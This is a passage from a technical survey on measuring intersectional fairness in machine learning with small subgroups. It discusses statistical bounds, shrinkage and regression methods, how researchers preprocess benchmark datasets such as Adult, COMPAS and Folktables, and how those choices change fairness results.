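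The method resamples the test data many times. For each resample, it calculates how much each subgroup's gap differs from the gap measured in the original data, multiplies this difference by a factor that depends on the subgroup's size, and records the largest result across subgroups. The 95th percentile of these recorded values sets the margins for all subgroups.

The size factor is necessary because tiny subgroups vary so wildly that they would otherwise determine the margin for everyone. Cherian and Candès set a threshold, 1% of the data in their experiments, below which the factor changes. For a subgroup with share a of the data, the recommended version gives

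margin proportional to max(a, 0.01)^1.5 / a²

Quartering a subgroup's size doubles its margin when the subgroup stays above 1% of the data, as with an ordinary standard error, but multiplies the margin by 16 below 1%. The margin for Adult's smallest subgroup would be about 6.5 times as wide as for a subgroup with exactly 1% of the data. For a single community in Communities and Crime, it would be about 400 times as wide, so the bound would be useless.

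The guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the bounds were correct in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 records, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès use a more lenient standard for flagging subgroups that a model may treat badly, since a false flag does less damage than a false assurance of fairness. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of flags that are false below a chosen level, such as 10%. At that level, the procedure ranks the subgroups by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.10 × its rank / the number of subgroups. It flags that subgroup and all those ranked before it. With 48 subgroups, a subgroup flagged alone must have a p-value of at most about 0.002, but if 20 are flagged, the largest of their p-values can be as high as about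 0.042.

The audit was tested on 2018 census data from California, with samples of 100 to 3,200 people. The true values were calculated from everyone not used in training. Over 1,000 trials, the share of flags that were false was well below 10% at every sample size. This rate doesn't measure how many badly treated subgroups the audit missed. On the COMPAS data, the audit flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25 for having a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

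Wang and colleagues point out another problem with auditing many subgroups. The largest difference between any two subgroups ignores all the others, so true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give the same score as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. They suggest also reporting whether subgroups that more often have positive labels get higher true positive rates. In one census task, a reweighting method cut the largest difference from 13.9 to 2.8 points, but the subgroup with the highest share of positive labels still had an average rank of 1.6 out of 4 by true positive rate, while the subgroup with the lowest share had 3.0.

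Correlating the rankings is useful for large subgroups like theirs. With few examples per subgroup, noise would reorder the rankings and weaken the correlation, so a model could look less tied to existing inequalities only because the test set was small.

More recent work uses unlabelled records. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that estimates missing outcomes and combines the estimates with the known outcomes. This could help a bank that has thousands of applicants but knows the outcomes of only a few. Every record in Adult and in Communities and Crime already has a label, so the method would not help with those datasets.

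The methods need different data and fail in different ways when a subgroup has five records:

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Output | With five records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | One half is a reasonable starting guess | Outcome counts by subgroup | One rate per subgroup | 2 of 5 becomes 0.43 |
| Hierarchical regression (Foulds and colleagues) | Subgroups mostly follow their attributes' separate effects | Outcomes and protected attributes | A range of plausible fairness scores | Estimate depends mostly on other subgroups |
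| Structured regression (Herlihy and colleagues) | A few effects explain most differences | Subgroup scores, plus any explanatory factors | Score and confidence interval | More accurate on average, but the interval is still wide |
| Synthetic records (van Breugel and colleagues) | The generator reproduces the subgroup correctly | Full test records | Score and interval | Interval may be too wide to use |
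| Simultaneous bounds (Cherian and Candès) | Independent records and a large sample | Predictions and outcomes on held-out data | Bounds or flags for all subgroups | Bound is usually useless |

### When a subgroup is unlike its neighbours

The main objection to borrowing is that it assumes a small subgroup resembles others, while the reason to study intersections is that it may not. The classifier in the fairness gerrymandering example passes all Black men and white women and fails everyone else. If the test set has many people from the other three subgroups but only five Black women, a regression that adds up the effects of race and gender would predict that nearly all Black women pass, when in fact none do.

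Shrinkage towards the average works better here because the other subgroups differ so much that the estimate of τ would be large and the shrinkage weak. It is most likely to mislead when the other subgroups are all alike, because a low τ then pulls the one exception strongly towards the rest.

Wang and colleagues used census data to test whether subgroups resemble each other. They trained each model on one subgroup, with the same number of records for each, and tested all the models on Black women. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, as a percentage. The margins are 1 to 2 points.

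| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Long commute | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, it made little difference which subgroup the model was trained on. For insurance and commuting, Wang and colleagues trained on the best mix of Black men and white women, then replaced some of them with Black women. This hardly helped for insurance but did help for commuting, so the related subgroups were not a full substitute in the commuting task. The results are noisy and concern training rather than evaluation, but they suggest that borrowing data from related subgroups may work for one task and fail for another, even with the same subgroups.

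A fairness score alone can't show whether race and gender each have a separate effect on decisions or only their combination does. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, simulated loan decisions with each kind of bias in separate datasets. Smoothed differential fairness did not distinguish the two, and other common measures also rose steadily as either kind of bias grew stronger.

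A small example shows why. These two models have the same ε, 0.41, because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates:

| Positive prediction rates | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Combined effect only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The last column does separate them. It equals the rate for Black women, minus the rates for Black men and white women, plus the rate for white men.

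Kanubala and Valera also found that most measures gave higher scores for separate effects of race and gender than for a combined effect. This is weaker evidence, since the scores depend on how strong the researchers made each bias. Their "intersectional" dataset doesn't fit their own definition, which requires race and gender to have no separate effects. Changing the outcomes of Black women alone also changes the averages for women and for Black people. Sparsity doesn't explain the failure to tell the two kinds of bias apart, since each simulated subgroup had about 2,500 people.

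The hierarchical model and structured regression both borrow information across subgroups, but they allow each subgroup to depart from its attributes' separate effects. Herlihy and colleagues use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether adding interactions improves the model. In simulated data with a true interaction between age and race, the test detected the interaction. But it also reported a highly significant interaction in data where only the number of diagnoses mattered.

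The result can also depend on what counts as a record. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 audio clips that researchers had used to test speech recognition programs. When they treated the clips as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when Herlihy and colleagues averaged the error rates for each speaker, the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They rightly conclude that an interaction may still exist.

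With five records, such a test is unlikely to detect an interaction. Even if the rates for the other three subgroups were known exactly, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 0.18 at a rate of 0.20. The estimate would need a magnitude of about 0.35 to be significant, so the test would usually miss an interaction of −0.2. The model would then estimate the subgroup's rate mostly from its neighbours, without good evidence that the subgroup resembles them.

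An audit should report the raw count next to any shrunk estimate. A reader who sees "2 of 5" beside an estimate of 0.25 can tell that the estimate is based mostly on data from outside the subgroup.

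## Surveys of how researchers use these datasets

Surveys of fairness research suggest that researchers often drop small subgroups or merge them into larger ones before training, so an audit of the resulting data can't include those subgroups' raw counts.

### Which datasets researchers choose

Of the 226 datasets that Fabris and colleagues found, only nine appeared in ten or more of the 558 articles they surveyed. Adult appeared in 21% of the articles, COMPAS in 15% and German Credit in 6%. CivilComments was not among the top nine, and the tenth most popular dataset appeared in seven articles, so CivilComments appeared in at most seven. The survey ended in June 2021, two years after Jigsaw described the labelled comments, so it probably understates their current use.

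Fabris and colleagues think Adult owes much of its popularity to influential early papers that used it. Those papers gave anyone with a new method a reason to use it too, if only to show that they hadn't made up data to suit the method. Ding and colleagues traced Adult's first use in fairness research to a 2009 paper, and by 2021 they had found more than 300 papers that used it. The software toolkits AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn also include it as a standard example.

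*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) checked whether these habits had changed by counting dataset uses in 2023 papers from two conferences, FAccT and ICML. Adult was still the most used dataset, with 13 of 64 uses (20%), and Communities and Crime had five. In the study's older set of papers, Adult had 84 of 280 uses (30%). The drop is weak evidence of a shift away from Adult. If both sets are treated as samples of wider practice, the difference has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. The 2023 count also included papers on images and text, while the older one covered only classification with tables, and this change alone would lower Adult's share.

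Adult is also the most used fairness dataset in software engineering research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists 48 studies that use it and 30 that use COMPAS.

### Which groups survive preprocessing

For their main survey, Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments from 142 papers, where an experiment means one paper's use of one dataset. They looked most closely at how 69 papers on COMPAS handled race, which the dataset records in six categories. For 59 of the papers, the text, appendices or code gave enough information to work out what the researchers had done:

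| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Papers |
|---|---|
| Removed everyone in some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |

Of the 59 papers, 53 used only two groups. They most commonly kept African-American and Caucasian defendants and discarded everyone else. Only the paper that kept all six groups treated Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

Merging groups keeps their members in the data, whereas removing a group means the model is neither trained nor evaluated on its members. Both practices also harm the evaluation of intersectional subgroups. For example, a researcher who has dropped all Native American defendants can't evaluate a model on Native American women.

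The omitted groups were always the smaller ones. Simson and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers worry about unstable estimates, even if they rarely say so. They also suspect convenience, because many fairness methods are easier to use and compare with only two groups. If they are right about the first reason, much of the field has been responding to sampling error by leaving out small groups, and readers can't see this in the results. If papers reported those groups with wide confidence intervals, readers would at least know the groups exist.

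The figure of 53 in 59 applies to race in COMPAS, and Simson and colleagues did not make the same count for Adult. Researchers face the same temptation with Adult's smallest racial categories, but the rate there could be higher or lower.

Some intersections can't be studied at any sample size, because the dataset lacks the attribute. None of the 36 tabular datasets in the survey records religion. Three record a disability or health condition, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. CivilComments has labels for religion and disability, but they describe what a comment mentions, so they can't substitute for data about people's own attributes.

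Papers document protected attributes better than prediction targets or input features. Among 262 experiments with a prediction task, 23 (9%) gave too little information to identify the protected attributes, compared with 41 (16%) for the target and 98 (37%) for the input features. In another 34, a reader would have to guess the input features. Only 39% of all experiments came with code for the analysis.

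Even when a paper names the protected attribute, readers may not be able to tell which groups it compared. In 10 of the 69 COMPAS papers, Simson and colleagues could not determine how the researchers had handled race. Researchers who document their choices clearly can still make poor ones. Of 22 papers on German Credit, 10 reported extracting each applicant's sex from a column that can't provide it. According to Fabris and colleagues, that column uses the same code for single men as for women who are or have been married.

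### How much preprocessing changes the results

Simson and colleagues tested the effect of these choices on Bank Marketing, a dataset of phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. The papers used two versions of the file and treated age, job or marital status as protected. Those that used age split it into two groups in three different ways.

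For each of the seven versions, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models, averaged the results over ten train–test splits, and ranked the models by performance and by fairness. They compared the rankings between versions using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.75 for performance rankings but only 0.04 for rankings by the gap in true positive rates, so the fairest model in one paper's version of the data could be among the least fair in another's.

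Part of this is expected. A model that treats age groups alike may still treat married and single people differently, so versions with different protected attributes measure different disparities. The average of 0.04 combines comparisons between such versions with comparisons where only the age cut-off changed, and differences in the second group are more worrying.

Sampling error probably contributes too. Rankings by parity gap were more stable than rankings by true positive rate, which Simson and colleagues attribute to the parity gap being calculated from more records. One could separate noise from the effect of preprocessing by ranking the same models twice on one version of the data, with different splits each time. If those two rankings also disagreed, preprocessing would not be the main cause.

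### Whether larger census datasets solve the problem

Critics have objected to Adult's prediction task, labels and racial categories as well as its size. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived because it is hard to see who would benefit from predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. Some labels are wrong because people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. One racial category combines Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and researchers cannot separate them by recoding the data.

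Ding and colleagues focused on the $50,000 threshold, varying it between $6,000 and $70,000 in their rebuilt data and applying three standard fairness methods at each level. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so testing a method only on the original Adult can understate how much accuracy it loses. A lower threshold also gives more people a positive label. If half of Adult's smallest subgroup counted as high earners instead of a quarter, the margin of error on its true positive rate would shrink from about ±0.30 to ±0.22.

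"Retiring Adult" introduced five prediction tasks to replace Adult, built from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey, and released in the Folktables software package. For 2018, the tasks range in size from 620,937 people (predicting whether someone still lives at last year's address) to 3,236,107 (predicting employment). ACSIncome, the closest substitute for Adult, has 1,664,500 people and the same $50,000 threshold. By 2018, $50,000 was a less extreme income, and 37% of the people in ACSIncome earn more.

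These numbers are large enough to fix the problem for Adult's usual subgroups if the researcher uses data from the whole country. The table shows results for a subgroup that makes up 0.39% of the data, the same share as Adult's smallest subgroup. It assumes that the subgroup has the same proportion of high earners as everyone else and that the model correctly identifies 60% of them.

| Data | People in the subgroup | In a 20% test set | High earners in the test set | Margin for the true positive rate |
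|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 192 | 38 | 10 | ±0.30 |
| ACSIncome, whole US | 6,543 | 1,309 | 483 | ±0.04 |
| ACSIncome, average state | 128 | 26 | 9 | ±0.31 |

The last row matters because Folktables also provides a separate dataset for each state and for Puerto Rico. These average about 33,000 people for ACSIncome, fewer than in Adult, so a researcher who picks a typical state still has the problem of small subgroups.

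Pooling data from the whole country isn't always acceptable, because Ding and colleagues found that fairness gaps, and the effects of fairness methods, vary greatly between states. A precise national estimate could therefore be wrong for every state. They also found that fairness measures changed less over time than accuracy did, which suggests pooling years instead of states. Combining the five years from 2014 to 2018 would give the subgroup about 640 people in an average state and cut the margin to about ±0.14.

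Dividing people into finer subgroups quickly offsets the advantage of ACSIncome's larger size. ACSIncome has 34 times as many records as Adult, but using five more binary attributes reduces the average subgroup to about the same size as in Adult. With the 18 binary attributes that Kim and colleagues use for Communities and Crime, ACSIncome would average six people per possible subgroup. The American Community Survey also covers ancestry, citizenship, language and disability, so researchers can easily define finer subgroups.

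Ding and colleagues report that larger datasets did not necessarily reduce the gaps between groups. A larger test set only lets researchers measure those gaps more precisely.

Folktables has no substitute for Communities and Crime, because all five Folktables tasks are about individuals rather than communities. There is less need to replace CivilComments, because the full dataset is already large.

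### What recent papers report about small groups

Simson and colleagues recorded which data and attributes each paper used, but not subgroup sizes, the number of splits or whether the paper reported confidence intervals. The table compares the Adult experiments from three recent papers on those last three points. The papers were chosen because they deal with small groups, so they aren't a representative sample, and ordinary practice is probably less careful.

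| | Kim and colleagues | Ferrara and colleagues | *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Sex, race, age, marital status | Race, age, sex | Race, sex, age, born in the US |
| Coding | Two values each | Several values for race and age | Several values for race, four age bands |
| Groups | 16 | 88 | About 228 |
| Smallest groups | 192 people in the dataset | Two people in a test set | Two people in the training data |
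| Random splits | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Uncertainty | Averages over splits | An interval for each group | Intervals built into one overall score |
| Rule for small groups | No fairness penalty below a size cut-off | Bayesian interval | Little penalty until a gap is statistically clear |

The group counts aren't directly comparable. Kim and colleagues count only full intersections, which specify a value for every attribute, while the other two papers also count marginal groups and partial combinations. Under the broader rule, Kim and colleagues' four binary attributes would give 3⁴ − 1 = 80 groups, because each attribute can take either value or be left unspecified. The counting rule therefore accounts for most of the difference between 16 and 88.

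Even within one paper, the coding of race can depend on the dataset. Kim and colleagues give race two values in Adult but four in an extra experiment on ACSIncome. They merge the smallest racial groups in the dataset where those groups have the fewest members, which makes the method easier to apply but the results harder to compare between datasets.

In their 2026 paper, which relies on size weighting, Němeček and colleagues define subgroups by simple combinations of attribute values. This lets an auditor name the worst-treated group, which might otherwise consist of parts of several groups. They also suggest choosing cut-offs that mean something outside the dataset, such as age 40 for employment in the US. Most papers give weaker reasons for their cut-offs. They say recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

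Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, use "sparsity" in a sense that has nothing to do with the number of records. They put the groups' scores in a list and call it sparse if a few large values dominate it. One of their measures is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. For d groups with scores w₁ to w_d,

Gini index = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2d × sum of all scores)

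If four groups have positive prediction rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the index is 0.25. If all four rates halve, the index stays at 0.25, while the largest difference between groups falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The index therefore reflects relative gaps between low rates, which look small when measured as a simple difference. Unlike the largest difference, it also takes every group into account.

The formula doesn't include group size, so a group of one counts as much as a group of 10,000. If every group had a single member, a model that gave 30% of them a positive prediction would have a Gini index of 0.70, whether it chose them at random or discriminated. Communities and Crime, with an average of 1.7 communities per subgroup, is not far from this case. A paper can therefore report low "sparsity", as Sheng and colleagues define it, on data that are very sparse in the ordinary sense, or the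 reverse.

### Which recommendations researchers have followed

Researchers now use the larger census data too, mostly alongside Adult. Folktables came second in the 2023 count by Simson and colleagues, with 10 uses to Adult's 13. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses Adult, Communities and Crime, and Folktables. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs its main tests on 120 census tasks and uses Adult to check that the results hold beyond those tasks. This seems a sensible use of Adult, since readers can compare a method with older work without the conclusions depending on Adult.

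Simson and colleagues also asked researchers to stop discarding small groups, to report the uncertainty of their scores, and to say plainly whether a method works with more than two groups. Ferrara and colleagues meet much of this request, but several other recent papers avoid small groups by design:

- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests fairness methods on Adult and ACSIncome with two-valued protected attributes, on the grounds that most fairness definitions and methods were developed for that setting.
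- *FairSplit* (2026) uses five datasets, but forms intersectional groups only in COMPAS, where gender and age give four groups. The smallest has 5% of the data, about 13 times the share of Adult's smallest subgroup.
- *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses the rebuilt Adult data and about 1.6 million ACSIncome records, as Ding and colleagues would advise, but keeps only Black and white defendants in COMPAS.

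The last example suggests that researchers can adopt the advice to use a larger dataset without adopting the advice to keep every racial group. Loading a larger dataset takes a few lines of code, but keeping every group may require a different fairness method, and some of the results will be too uncertain to present as main findings.

Papers still report different sizes for Adult. The UCI version has 48,842 rows, but *Where to Intervene?* reports 47,621 people. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a corpus of 44 datasets meant to make fairness research more reproducible, lists 32,560. That is one row fewer than Adult's training file, so the corpus probably leaves out the test file and uses the first row of data as column headings. At that size, Adult's smallest subgroup would have about 128 people instead of 192.

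*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes Adult and four other benchmarks as needing no additional preprocessing or cleaning. The paper loads them through AI Fairness 360, and its description may be true in practice for toolkit users. However, someone still had to decide how to handle Adult's incomplete rows and whether race should have two values or five.

Adult and CivilComments are also used in research on language models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a case study on software fairness, compares methods for reducing bias on Adult for sex and for race, but not for the two combined. Marchenko and Somov tested their prompts for Gemma 3 on CivilComments, again on marginal groups. Both datasets have been public for years, so a language model may have been trained on the records and their labels. In that case, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model performs on new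 people or comments. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* avoids this problem by pretraining its own models only on synthetic data, so every real dataset is new to them.
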